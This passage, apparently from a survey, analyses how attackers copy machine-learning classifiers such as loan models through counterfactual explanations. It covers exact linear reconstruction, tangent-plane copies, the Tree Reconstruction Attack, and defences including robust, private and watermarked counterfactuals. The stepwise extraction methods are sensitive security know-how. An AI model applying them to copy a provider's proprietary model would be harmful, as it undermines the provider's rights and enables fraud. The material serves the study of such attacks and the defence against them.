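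The results on boundary search are more relevant to counterfactuals. The explanation-free attack halves the gap between differently labelled records eight times and trains on the midpoints. Adding this search to Autolycus raised fidelity by an average of 1.6 points, with gains of 4.7 for random forests and 2.5 for logistic regression. For naive Bayes classifiers, which model how the features are distributed in each class, almost all of the gain came from spreading the queries more widely, which added 6.4 points. Counterfactuals may therefore help much less against some targets than others, since they add points near the boundary but do little to cover the rest of the feature space. The breakdown used a single data split, and its figure for boundary search includes some of the effect of the cut-offs.

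Boundary search uses a large share of a small query budget. With 100 queries, the explanation-free attack used up to 40 on halving and up to 15 on spreading its queries out, and it sometimes did worse than Autolycus. With 250 queries, it did better than Autolycus in the examples Magara and colleagues report. A counterfactual service supplies a point near the boundary in one call, so its advantage over searching with labels is probably largest at budgets of about 100 queries or fewer.

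## Reconstructing a model exactly from counterfactuals

Closeness to the decision boundary hurts an attacker who trains on counterfactuals as ordinary labelled points. It helps an attacker who assumes that each counterfactual lies on the boundary and turns it into an equation. Suppose the target model is linear and its boundary is $a\cdot x=b$, where the attacker knows neither the weights $a$ nor the constant $b$. A counterfactual $w$ on the boundary satisfies

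$$a\cdot w=b.$$

A label gives the attacker only an inequality, because it shows that $a\cdot x$ is above or below $b$ but not by how much.

In the running example, the boundary is $3x_1+4x_2=10$ and the target refuses the query $(0,0)$. Suppose two attackers have this query and its closest Euclidean counterfactual. One draws a line through the counterfactual, at right angles to the line from the query. The other trains a maximum-margin surrogate. The table gives the displacement of each attacker's boundary from the target's, with negative numbers meaning towards the refused applicants:

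| Confidence threshold | Line through the counterfactual | Maximum-margin surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.6 | +0.08 | −0.96 |
| 0.9 | +0.44 | −0.78 |
| 0.99 | +0.92 | −0.54 |

The first attacker's error is the counterfactual's distance past the boundary. It falls to zero as the counterfactual approaches the boundary, while the second attacker's error grows.

### Linear models

Otto and colleagues worked out how many counterfactuals are enough to reveal a linear boundary under different distance measures. They assume the provider returns exact closest counterfactuals and that every feature can take any real value. Their results also cover logistic regression, because a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a fixed score.

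The ball argument behind the right-angle result also works for other norms. If the ball around the query is smooth where it touches the boundary, only one flat surface can touch it there without cutting into it, so that surface must be the boundary. In algebra, if $f$ is the norm that measures distance, the closest counterfactual $w$ of a query $x$ satisfies

$$\lambda a=\nabla f(w-x)$$

for some non-zero number $\lambda$. The attacker knows both points and can calculate the gradient on the right, which gives the weights up to a common factor. Putting $w$ into the boundary equation then gives the constant. A single counterfactual is therefore enough under any norm that is differentiable away from zero.

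Under the Euclidean distance, the counterfactual of $(0,0)$ is $(1.2,\,1.6)$ and the gradient there is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The attacker's boundary is $0.6x_1+0.8x_2=2$, which is the target's boundary equation divided by 5.

The method works even when the line from the query to the counterfactual does not meet the boundary at a right angle. Suppose the provider measures distance by cubing the changes, adding them and taking the cube root. The closest counterfactual is then about $(1.31,\,1.52)$, and the gradient is proportional to the squares of these changes, 1.72 and 2.30, which are in the correct ratio of 3 to 4. An attacker who wrongly assumed the Euclidean distance would get a boundary tilted about 4 degrees from the true one.

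Under the Manhattan distance the ball is a diamond, and it usually touches the boundary at a corner. Many lines can touch a corner without cutting into the diamond. The counterfactual of $(0,0)$ is $(0,\,2.5)$, where the Manhattan norm has a set of possible gradients, called the subdifferential, that contains every pair $(v,1)$ with $v$ between −1 and 1. The true ratio of the weights, 0.75, is in this range, but so are infinitely many other ratios.

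The attacker needs more points on the boundary, but some queries return a point the attacker already has. The Manhattan counterfactual of $(0,1)$ is also $(0,\,2.5)$, because the generator changes only the second feature. Otto and colleagues prove that one direction of change works for every query to a linear model, up to its length and sign. Their algorithm finds this direction with one query, then sends $d$ more, where $d$ is the number of features, chosen so that each counterfactual adds new information. The total is $d+1$ queries, or up to $2d-1$ if the first few lie exactly on the boundary. With ten features, the attacker would normally need at most 11 queries under the Manhattan distance and one under the Euclidean.

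The paper illustrates the method with the boundary $2x_1-x_2=3$ and the $L_\infty$ distance, which counts only the largest change to any feature. The query $(3,0)$ returns $(2,1)$, so the direction is $(-1,1)$. The attacker uses that direction as the next query, and $(-1,1)$ returns $(1,-1)$. The two counterfactuals give the equations

$$2a_1+a_2=b,\qquad a_1-a_2=b.$$

Only the ratios matter, so the attacker can set $b=1$. Adding the equations gives $3a_1=2$, so $a=(2,-1)/3$, which is the target's boundary divided by 3. The paper mistakenly prints the second weight as $+1/3$, which would give 1/3 instead of 1 at the point $(1,-1)$. The attacker needed two queries instead of three because the counterfactual that revealed the direction also supplied an equation.

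An attacker who sees only labels can approach the boundary by repeated searching but never reaches it exactly. Otto and colleagues cite an older result in which the number of label queries grows with the logarithm of the required precision.

### Small errors in the counterfactual

The single-query result depends heavily on the counterfactual being the closest one. Suppose a generator returns $(1.6,\,1.3)$ for the query $(0,0)$ under the Euclidean distance. This point is on the boundary and only 3% further from the query than the closest counterfactual, so a provider could regard it as excellent. But it lies 0.5 to one side of the closest counterfactual, so an attacker who used its direction from the query would reconstruct a boundary tilted by 14 degrees.

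An attacker with several counterfactuals can ignore their directions and use only the fact that they lie on the boundary. For a linear target with $d$ features, $d$ suitably spread boundary points determine the boundary, even if they aren't the closest points and the attacker doesn't know the distance measure. Exact optimality and a known distance reduce the number of queries needed from $d$ to one.

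Overshoot is harder to correct. If the counterfactuals for refused applicants all lie the same distance past the boundary, the equations describe a line parallel to it, and adding more equations gives the same wrong constant. The attacker needs to know the threshold, use ordinary queries to find where the label changes, or get a counterfactual for a point on the other side of the boundary, as DualCF does.

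Limits on the features cause a different problem. For the earlier bank applicant, whose debt could not go below zero, the changes were +5 in income and −2 in debt. Inferring the weights from these changes would give a ratio of 5 to −2, but the true ratio is 1 to −2. The point is still on the boundary, so it still gives a usable equation.

### Deducing labels from a fixed set of answers

People who pool their old loan decisions cannot choose the queries. Otto and colleagues show how to find every label that follows from a fixed set of answers from a linear model, even when the answers do not determine the boundary. If every boundary consistent with the answers puts a new applicant $x$ on the refused side, the model must refuse $x$.

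Labels alone can determine a linear model's decisions at other points. If the target refuses $(1,1)$ and approves $(2,2)$, it must also refuse $(0,0)$, because the three points lie on a line and a linear model's decision can change only once along a line.

A counterfactual determines the model's decision in more cases. With the refused query $(0,0)$ and its Manhattan counterfactual $(0,\,2.5)$, the possible boundaries are the lines $vx_1+x_2=2.5$ with $v$ between −1 and 1. The model must therefore refuse everyone with $x_2<2.5-|x_1|$, such as $(1,1)$, and approve everyone with $x_2>2.5+|x_1|$. The decision for $(3,1)$ is still unknown because it depends on $v$. A Euclidean counterfactual would have determined the decision in every case.

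With more features and more answers, the test becomes a standard optimisation problem, linear when only labels are used and conic quadratic when counterfactuals are included. Existing solvers handle both efficiently. Someone deciding whether to apply for a loan might prefer this test to a trained surrogate, because it separates certain answers from guesses. Those answers are certain only if the lender's model is linear and its counterfactuals are the closest possible.

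### Curved boundaries

The closest Euclidean counterfactual also reveals the direction of a curved boundary, since the line from the query meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. For a query $x$ and its counterfactual $w$, the flat surface that touches the boundary at $w$ consists of every point $u$ with

$$(w-x)\cdot(u-w)=0.$$

Dissanayake and Dutta use these tangent planes to copy a target whose approved region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Such a region lies entirely on one side of each tangent plane, so the attacker's copy approves only inputs on that side of every plane. These inputs form a polytope that encloses the true region, so the copy approves everyone the target approves. It also wrongly approves people whose inputs fall in the gaps between the polytope's flat faces and the curved boundary.

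Suppose the target approves inputs inside a circle of radius 1, and the attacker's refused queries are spaced evenly around it. Four counterfactuals give a square, eight an octagon and so on. The circle's area is 3.14:

| Counterfactuals | Area of the copy | Area wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 3.31 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 3.18 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 3.15 | 0.01 |

After the first rows, doubling the number of counterfactuals cuts the error to about a quarter. The general result for $n$ random queries and $d$ features is that the expected error, measured on uniform points, is of order

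$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

as $n$ becomes large. The boundary has $d-1$ dimensions, so the typical spacing between $n$ points on it is proportional to $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. The gap between a smooth surface and its tangent plane grows with the square of the distance from the point of contact, which doubles the exponent.

This rate gets much worse as features are added. Halving the error takes $2^{(d-1)/2}$ times as many queries:

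| Features | Queries needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as many |
| 3 | 2 times |
| 5 | 4 times |
| 11 | 32 times |
| 21 | 1,024 times |

With 11 features, the error is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$, so an attacker who has used 100 queries would need a total of 3,200 to halve the error and about 100,000 to halve it again.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the initial error, and it applies only to copies built from tangent planes. The neural-network surrogates in the earlier experiments reached fidelities above 90% on HELOC, which has ten features, with a few hundred queries, so having many features does not by itself protect a model. Dissanayake and Dutta also tested the rate on spherical boundaries, which are hard to approximate with flat faces. The error fell faster than the theorem's rate, which is consistent with the theorem giving an upper limit on the error.

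Convexity is the more restrictive assumption. Nothing in the design of most neural networks makes the approved region convex, although some special designs guarantee it. If the refused region is convex instead, the same method can enclose that region, but Dissanayake and Dutta expect it to need more closely spaced queries. Small gaps between queries can become large gaps along the boundary. When the refused region is a circle of radius 1, for example, the queries $(0.1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.1)$ are 0.14 apart, but their counterfactuals are 1.41 apart. If the boundary bends both ways, neither region is an intersection of half-spaces and the theorem does not apply.

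### Neural networks with flat pieces

The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so tangent planes are useful even when the boundary is not convex. One closest counterfactual on each piece is enough to recover that piece. Dissanayake and Dutta use this to bound the probability that random queries recover the whole boundary.

The bound uses the same small cubes as the Lipschitz argument for clamping, with every feature scaled to the range 0 to 1, and assumes that the boundary is flat inside each cube it crosses. Let $k$ be the number of cubes it crosses. For each of these cubes, some region of the input space contains the queries whose closest counterfactuals fall on the boundary inside that cube. Let $v^*$ be the volume of the smallest such region. One uniformly random query misses it with probability $1-v^*$, and $n$ queries all miss it with probability $(1-v^*)^n$.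 There are $k$ regions to hit, so

$$P(\text{full recovery})\ge 1-k(1-v^*)^n.$$

With $k=50$ and $v^*=0.01$, the bound is 10% for 400 queries, 96% for 700 and 99.8% for 1,000. Below 390 queries, the bound is negative, so it gives no information.

The volume of the smallest region, $v^*$, affects the number of queries much more than the number of cubes, $k$, does. A guarantee of 95% takes about 690 queries in this example. Doubling $k$ raises that to about 760, while dividing $v^*$ by ten raises it to about 6,900. However, the regions do not overlap and their total volume is at most 1, so $v^*$ cannot be larger than $1/k$. A more convoluted boundary crosses more cubes and leaves less volume for each.

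The bound can far exceed the number of queries an attacker needs. With ten features and cubes of side 0.1, a flat boundary straight across the input space crosses a billion cubes, and the bound guarantees recovery only after more than 20 billion queries, although one counterfactual reveals a flat boundary completely. The gap arises because the bound requires a counterfactual in every cube, even when many cubes contain parts of the same piece. Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that they cannot calculate $k$ or $v^*$ exactly, and an attacker who doesn't know them cannot tell when to stop.

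For linear targets, the paper has a sharper result that compares one-sided and two-sided counterfactuals. With two-sided counterfactuals, any single query reveals the boundary. With one-sided counterfactuals, the attacker needs at least one refusal, so the probability of success after $n$ random queries is

$$1-(1-v)^n,$$

where $v$ is the share of the input space that the target refuses. If $v$ is 0.3, the probability is 30% after one query, 83% after five and 97% after ten. One-sided counterfactuals therefore offer a linear model little protection. An attacker who can choose queries would not need even ten, because an invented applicant with no income and heavy debts would probably get a refusal immediately.

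Even with two-sided counterfactuals, a single query may fail if limits on the features stop the counterfactual from lying straight ahead.

These theorems show what closest counterfactuals could reveal, but Dissanayake and Dutta point out that exact closest counterfactuals are hard to generate. They copied their real-data targets using clamping instead of tangent planes.

### Copying decision trees and forests

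Exact recovery also works in practice for decision trees. Each split tests one feature, as in "is income above 40?", so a tree divides the input space into rectangular boxes and gives each box one label. A random forest combines the votes of many trees. Its boundary also runs parallel to the axes, so a single tree can represent it exactly.

Khouna and colleagues designed the Tree Reconstruction Attack for these models. The attacker sends the provider a query together with a box, and asks for a counterfactual inside that box. The attack starts with the whole input space as its only box and repeats four steps until no boxes remain:

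1. Take the next box and query its centre.
2. Ask for a counterfactual of the centre within the box.
3. If there is one, cut the box at the new value of each feature that changed, and add the resulting boxes to the list.
4. If there is none, give the whole box the label of its centre.

In the paper's example, the input space is a square with both features between 0 and 1. The attacker queries the centre, $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and gets the counterfactual $(0.5,\,0.4)$. Only the second feature has changed, so the model must have a split at $x_2=0.4$, and the attacker cuts the square into two boxes there. In the upper box, the next counterfactual reveals a split at $x_1=0.7$. After three rounds, the attacker has an accurate map of part of the square and a list of boxes still to explore.

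If those two splits were the only ones, and the target gave the lower box a single label, the attack would take five queries. Two would find the splits, and three would confirm that no other label occurs in the lower, upper left and upper right boxes. These confirmations distinguish the attack from training a surrogate, because once the list is empty, they prove that the copy agrees with the target on every possible input.

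The attacker can also stop early and still have a complete tree, because after each cut the attack provisionally gives one part the query's label and the other part the counterfactual's label. Khouna and colleagues explored the boxes in the order they were created, which spreads the early queries evenly across the space. A different order could improve the early copies but would not change the total number of queries.

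### Worst cases for the tree attack

The attack can waste queries when it finds splits in an unhelpful order. Suppose a target with three labels refuses everyone with $x_2$ below 0.3. Above that, it refers people with $x_1$ below 0.6 to a human and approves the rest. The centre of the square is 0.1 from the split on $x_1$ and 0.2 from the split on $x_2$, so the attack finds the split on $x_1$ first and cuts the square from top to bottom. It must then find the split on $x_2$ twice, once on each side. The whole attack takes seven queries, three to find splits and four for confirmations. Starting with the split on $x_2$ would have taken five.

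With more features, the repetition multiplies. If the target uses $s_i$ different split values on feature $i$, they can divide the space into as many as

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}(s_i+1)$$

boxes, like the squares of a chessboard. The worst-case number of queries is of this order. With ten features and three split values on each, there are 4 to the power of 10 boxes, or about a million, and the attack could need about 2.1 million queries.

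Khouna and colleagues compare this with the fewest queries that an all-knowing attacker would need to prove what the model is. They took the idea, called competitive analysis, from research on problems such as a robot mapping an unknown building. If $n$ is the total number of split values, the worst-case ratio of the two query counts is

$$\frac{2\prod_{i=1}^{d}(s_i+1)-1}{2n+1}.$$

In the three-label example, this ratio is 7/5. In slides from October 2025, Khouna and colleagues divide by $n+1$ instead, which makes it 7/3. The newer figure seems right for an attacker who already knows the model, because they have no splits to find and only need to confirm the three boxes.

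They also prove that no other attack that repeatedly cuts the space at the counterfactuals it receives has a better worst-case ratio, wherever it places its queries. A different kind of attack might do better.

### Measured query counts

Real targets were far easier to copy than the worst case. Khouna and colleagues trained random forests of five sizes on COMPAS, with five forests of each size. The attack copied every one exactly. The table gives the averages:

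| Trees in the forest | Nodes | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 7,317 | 95 |
| 100 | 18,369 | 130 |

The largest forests had about 38 times as many nodes as the smallest but took less than twice as many queries to reconstruct. Most of the nodes in a large forest are redundant, because different trees divide the space in similar ways. The dataset also made the attack easier, because three of the five features in this version of COMPAS are yes-or-no, so even a huge forest has few combinations of feature values to tell apart. The experiments with forests used no other dataset, so they do not show how the number of queries would grow for a forest with dozens of features.

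The tests on single decision trees were broader, with five datasets and 40 trees for each. They compared the Tree Reconstruction Attack with PathFinding, Tramèr and colleagues' method for trees, which uses no counterfactuals but requires the provider to reveal which leaf each query reaches. The Tree Reconstruction Attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries. Its lead was smaller for large trees trained on Adult and on a dataset of student performance, which both have more than 40 features after encoding. The worst-case formula would predict difficulty in these cases.

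### What the tree attack needs from the provider

Khouna and colleagues require each counterfactual only to be locally optimal, not the closest one overall. A counterfactual is locally optimal if no small adjustment would bring it closer to the query while keeping its new label. This is enough because of the shape of the boxes. Suppose a counterfactual raised income to 45 but the tree had no split there. Lowering the income slightly would bring the point closer without changing its label, so the point would not be locally optimal. Every changed feature must therefore lie exactly at a split. This argument works for both Euclidean and Manhattan distance, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the provider used.

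The main experiments used exact counterfactuals from OCEAN, which solves an optimisation problem for each query. Khouna and colleagues then repeated the experiments with a simple generator. It searches the training data for any record in the box with a different label, or tries up to 1,000 random points if there is none, and moves the point it finds towards the query until the label is about to change. For the forests, the query counts differed by less than two on average and every copy was still exact.

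An attacker could make the same adjustment to a provider's imprecise counterfactuals by repeatedly halving the gap, using about ten label queries per counterfactual. This can still give an exact copy of the model if the features take only whole numbers, but with continuous features the copy would be very close, not exact.

False "no counterfactual" answers do more damage. On Adult, the attack with the simple generator copied the decision trees almost perfectly, but not exactly, because the generator sometimes failed to find a counterfactual that existed. The attacker then marked the whole box as finished and never returned to it. If a differently labelled region fills a thousandth of the box and contains no training records, 1,000 random points miss it 37% of the time. DiCE, the generator in many of the surrogate experiments, often returned nothing when restricted to a box, so Khouna and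 colleagues did not use it for this attack.

Exact generators are becoming more practical for tree models. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) describes how to divide the input space in advance by which box with the desired label is nearest. The provider can then look up the closest counterfactual for any query without solving a new optimisation problem. A lender might adopt this method to give applicants the least demanding advice, but it would also give an attacker reliable answers.

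The attacker may find it harder to get the freedom to choose queries. Each box depends on earlier answers and is centred on an invented person, so, as with DualCF, a collection of old loan decisions is not enough. The provider must also accept a box with each query and explain approvals as well as refusals, because the attack needs a counterfactual whichever label the centre has. A paid prediction service or auditing interface fits these conditions better than a bank's letter to a refused applicant.

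## How the provider's choice of counterfactual changes what leaks

A provider chooses which kind of counterfactual to return, who receives one, how many queries to answer, and whether to add noise or a hidden mark. Each choice affects how well an attacker can copy the model. It can also affect applicants, who may have to make a larger change, get advice that fails, or get no explanation.

### Types of counterfactual

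Dissanayake and Dutta attacked HELOC models through six generators in turn, using one-sided counterfactuals. The targets had three hidden layers and the surrogates two. Each cell gives average fidelity in per cent, for ordinary training and then for clamping:

| Counterfactuals | Real records, 100 queries | Real records, 200 queries | Uniform points, 100 queries | Uniform points, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
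| Closest (Euclidean) | 91 / 95 | 93 / 96 | 91 / 93 | 93 / 95 |
| Sparse (Manhattan) | 93 / 95 | 94 / 96 | 89 / 92 | 91 / 95 |
| Actionable (DiCE) | 93 / 94 | 95 / 95 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 94 |
| Nearest accepted record | 93 / 95 | 94 / 96 | 93 / 93 | 94 / 95 |
| Robust (ROAR) | 91 / 92 | 93 / 95 | 87 / 85 | 92 / 92 |
| Autoencoder (C-CHVAE) | 77 / 80 | 78 / 82 | 90 / 89 | 85 / 78 |

With five of the six generators, the attacker reached at least 91% on real records from only 100 queries. Security is therefore a weak reason to choose among closest, sparse and actionable counterfactuals, and the provider can use whichever type helps applicants most. Many people would find it easier to change two features than ten, and they cannot act on advice to change something outside their control.

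On real records, ordinary surrogates did slightly worse with the closest counterfactuals than with the sparse, actionable or nearest-record ones, as the midpoint argument implies. Moving counterfactuals deeper into the approved region can therefore help an attacker who trains in the ordinary way. But the differences are only one or two points, and the results don't include standard deviations.

Returning the nearest accepted record guarantees a realistic example, but it can require a much larger change. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a generator that returns real training records with one based on Wachter and colleagues' method. The real records were about twice as far from the query on a large census dataset and more than 11 times as far on HELOC.

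Such a generator also reveals one customer's data to another. Using only a collection of these records, Babaei and colleagues could rank a random training record above a random record from outside the training set 62% of the time on COMPAS, but only 51 to 53% of the time on three larger datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

### The low fidelity with C-CHVAE

C-CHVAE compresses a record into a short code, changes the code until the decision switches, and decodes the result. It was the only generator in the table that substantially cut fidelity on real records, to between 77 and 82%. The attacker still learned a good deal, because a surrogate that gave everyone the same answer would score roughly 50% on HELOC, where the classes are nearly equal in size.

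High target probabilities alone do not seem to explain the C-CHVAE result. C-CHVAE, ROAR and the nearest-record generator all often returned points to which the target gave high probabilities, yet attackers copied the targets with 91 to 96% fidelity when using ROAR or the nearest-record generator. Distance from the boundary may still explain the difference, because a high probability does not establish a large distance, and C-CHVAE's points may have been further from the boundary than ROAR's.

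Mislabelled training data could have a similar effect. The attacker assumes that every counterfactual is an approval, so any that failed to change the decision would be mislabelled in the surrogate's training data. This seems unlikely here, because Guo, Choudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, found that practically all of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals on HELOC changed the decision, although for a different target model.

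The autoencoder may also turn many different applicants into similar, typical-looking records. The counterfactuals would then cluster in a small part of the approved region and leave most of the boundary unmarked. On uniform points, doubling the number of queries lowered fidelity from 90 to 85% with ordinary training and from 89 to 78% with clamping, which suggests that something about these counterfactuals is actively misleading.

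If the counterfactuals make the surrogate worse, an attacker can leave them out and train on the labels alone. The experiment did not test a surrogate trained this way, so it does not show how much protection would then remain. The result also comes from only one dataset and one pair of network designs.

These results count against Aïvodji and colleagues' prediction that surrogates could only improve as explanations became more realistic. C-CHVAE is designed to produce realistic counterfactuals but gave the worst surrogates, while the nearest-record generator, which returns real people's data, gave some of the best.

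The burden on applicants is uncertain. Guo and colleagues measured the distance between each query and its counterfactual by adding up the changes in all features. On business loans, the average was 6.9 for C-CHVAE, 7.6 for GrowingSpheres and 9.0 for DiCE. On credit card data, it was 4.4 for C-CHVAE and 4.0 for DiCE. C-CHVAE therefore does not always require larger changes than other common generators, but none of these three guarantees the smallest possible change.

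### Robust counterfactuals

Otto and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows the radius $\rho$ within which a robust counterfactual keeps its label can still recover a linear model exactly. If the target has the boundary $a\cdot x=b$ and refuses a query, the best robust counterfactual $w$ satisfies

$$a\cdot w-\rho\,\lVert a\rVert=b,$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector if the radius is Euclidean. For an approved query, the minus sign becomes a plus.

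In the running example, with the boundary $3x_1+4x_2=10$ and a radius of 0.5, the refused query $(0,0)$ gets the robust counterfactual $(1.5,\,2.0)$. An attacker who moves 0.5 back towards the query reaches $(1.2,\,1.6)$, the ordinary closest counterfactual. The attacker can then draw the boundary through that point, perpendicular to the line from the query.

The attacker needs labels as well, to know which sign to use in each equation. With $d$ features, these numbers of queries are enough to recover the boundary:

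| Distance measure | Ordinary counterfactuals | Robust counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, such as Euclidean | 1 | 1, plus 1 label |
| Not smooth, such as Manhattan | $d+1$ | $d+1$, plus $d+1$ labels |

With ten features and the Manhattan distance, the total rises from 11 queries to 22. Otto and colleagues conclude that robustness adds a layer of privacy. The added privacy is small, however, because the attacker needs only labels from the additional queries, and many services return a label with every counterfactual anyway. Under the Euclidean distance, an attacker with an ordinary counterfactual also needs one label to learn which side of the boundary is approved, so a working copy takes two queries whether the counterfactual is ordinary or robust.

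The attacker probably needs fewer labels than the table gives. For a linear model, the generator can move every refused applicant in one direction and every approved applicant in the opposite one. The direction of each change then shows which queries are on the same side of the decision boundary, and one label is enough to tell which side is which. The theorem gives a sufficient number of queries but does not prove that an attacker needs that many.

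Keeping the radius secret would help a little more. The attacker in the example would know that the boundary crosses the 2.5-unit segment between $(0,0)$ and $(1.5,\,2.0)$, but not where. But ten label queries, each halving the remaining interval, would locate the crossing to within about 0.002.

Robustness requires a larger change from applicants. The one at $(0,0)$ must move 2.5 instead of 2.0, or 25% more. An applicant at $(1,1)$, who is only 0.6 from approval, must move 1.1, or 83% more. The proportional increase is greatest for people who were nearly approved. The larger change makes their new application less likely to fail because of a small error in the data.

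ROAR's counterfactuals are designed to stay valid when the lender's model changes. On real records, they reduced the fidelity of clamped surrogates by three points at 100 queries and one point at 200, compared with the closest counterfactuals. A provider might reasonably choose robust counterfactuals for their reliability, but they offer little defence against copying.

### Limits on access

Giving counterfactuals only to refused applicants blocks attacks that need counterfactuals for inputs on both sides of the decision boundary, such as DualCF and the Tree Reconstruction Attack. It also made clamping less effective in the earlier HELOC comparison. However, an attacker can still recover a linear model from a single refused application and its counterfactual.

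When a lender explains only its refusals, approved applicants cannot learn how close they were to refusal or check that their approval did not rest on a mistake in their data. Audits are also harder, because an auditor sees explanations only for refusals.

A cap on queries would barely affect ordinary applicants, because few need more than a handful of explanations. But the cap would have to be well below 100, since Aïvodji and colleagues got fairly faithful copies with 100 real records. A limit that strict could also stop legitimate auditors, unless the provider exempts them.

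Providers can also monitor queries for suspicious patterns. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that this would stop their attack, because a small set of queries chosen in advance looks much like ordinary use. An attack that builds each query from the previous answer leaves more of a pattern to detect. Even then, a query that exactly matches an earlier counterfactual may come from an applicant who followed the advice.

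These limits apply only to explanations that an attacker requests from the provider. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish these from explanations that the attacker works out from the model's predictions and from those that other people have shared or lost. For example, applicants can pool their refusal letters without any of them exceeding a query limit. Switching off explanations would deprive every applicant of advice without stopping an attacker who can reconstruct similar explanations from labels or probabilities.

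### Private counterfactuals

Some researchers add noise through differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. A randomised procedure $A$ satisfies it with privacy budget $\epsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any outcome $O$,

$$\Pr[A(D_1)=O]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_2)=O].$$

Changing one record can make an outcome at most 2.5% more likely with a budget of 0.025, and about twice as likely with a budget of 0.75. Smaller budgets therefore require more noise.

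Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism*, add the noise while training an autoencoder, then average the codes of each class to get a prototype, a typical member of that class. To explain a decision, the method starts from the prototype of the desired class and looks for a nearby code whose decoded record gets that label and resembles the applicant. The deployed model does not change. Because they add the noise before anyone makes a query, more queries do not use up more of the privacy budget.

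The noise is added to sums over the training records, so it matters less when the dataset is large. For the networks that Yang and colleagues used on tabular data, the noise has a scale of $132/\epsilon$, which is 176 at a budget of 0.75 and 5,280 at 0.025. Noise that would overwhelm a sum over a small lender's records can have little effect on a sum over tens of thousands of people.

They measured how often the counterfactuals changed the model's decision, using 500 queries per dataset. The table gives the results in per cent:

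| Dataset | DiCE | C-CHVAE | Private, budget 0.75 | Private, budget 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 97.2 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
| Hospital readmissions | 89.2 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 82.6 |
| Home Credit loans | 90.2 | 86.2 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

The private counterfactuals worked about as often as DiCE's at the larger budget and three to seven percentage points less often at the smaller one. They were also further from the query than DiCE's, and about as far as C-CHVAE's. Guo and colleagues call this method's changes drastic and object that they make explanations less useful. The success rates suggest a milder loss, but they don't measure how much more people would have to change to follow the advice.

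Yang and colleagues conclude that their counterfactuals reduce the risk of model extraction. Differential privacy alone does not ensure this, because it protects the records in a dataset, whereas extraction copies the rule learned from them. A bank could train its whole model with differential privacy and publish every weight without breaking the guarantee. Any protection against extraction must therefore come from the counterfactuals being less informative, which may be due as much to starting the search from a typical class member as to the noise.

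The guarantee for training records also has gaps. The proof compares two datasets but keeps the deployed model the same, although that model was also trained on the records and may reveal something about them. Computing the averages for the prototypes also uses the training records again without adding more noise, and the autoencoder's privacy guarantee does not automatically cover that step.

### Watermarked counterfactuals

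A provider can try to detect copies afterwards instead of making copying harder. CFMark, by Guo and colleagues, shifts each counterfactual slightly before the applicant sees it. To choose the shifts, the provider simulates an attacker who trains a surrogate on the marked counterfactuals. The provider looks for shifts that make this surrogate more confident about the marked counterfactuals than the unmarked ones, while leaving the target's own probabilities almost unchanged.

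When the provider suspects that another model is a copy, it sends that model the marked and unmarked versions of many counterfactuals. If the model gives the marked versions significantly higher probabilities on average, the provider concludes that the model was trained on them. The test needs the suspected model's probabilities, so it does not work on a service that returns only labels.

Guo and colleagues tried the test on 1,800 surrogates. A third came from attackers who used only the model's ordinary predictions, a third from the method of Aïvodji and colleagues, and a third from DualCF. The table gives the F1 score for identifying the surrogates trained on counterfactuals:

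| Generator | Breast cancer | Credit card default | HELOC | Business loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| GrowingSpheres | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The average is about 0.89, but a test that flagged every model would score 0.80, because two-thirds of the surrogates had used counterfactuals. The average for C-CHVAE is also 0.80. The results for DiCE are much stronger and show that the marks can work.

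On the credit card data with DiCE, an early version of the test wrongly flagged 48 of 50 surrogates trained without counterfactuals. Guo and colleagues added a penalty for shifts that also raise the confidence of such models. As they strengthened the penalty, false positives fell to two and then to none, and the test still detected every surrogate trained on counterfactuals.

The marks make little difference to most applicants. On average, the share of counterfactuals that changed the decision fell by 1.3% and the distance from the query grew by 1.6%. The worst case was C-CHVAE on HELOC, where the share that worked fell from 100% to 94%, so about six in 100 people who followed the advice would still be refused. A provider could avoid this by checking each marked counterfactual against its own model before sending it.

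The marks also remained detectable after further training meant to remove them. When Guo and colleagues deleted around 60% of each surrogate's connections, the test still identified more than three-quarters of the surrogates, and the deletion made them less faithful. They did not test surrogates trained with clamping, which may not produce the extra confidence that the test detects.

Watermarks suit a provider whose main worry is a competitor selling a copied model. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that watermarks do not work against someone who keeps the copy private, such as a fraudster using it to find applications that the real model would accept.
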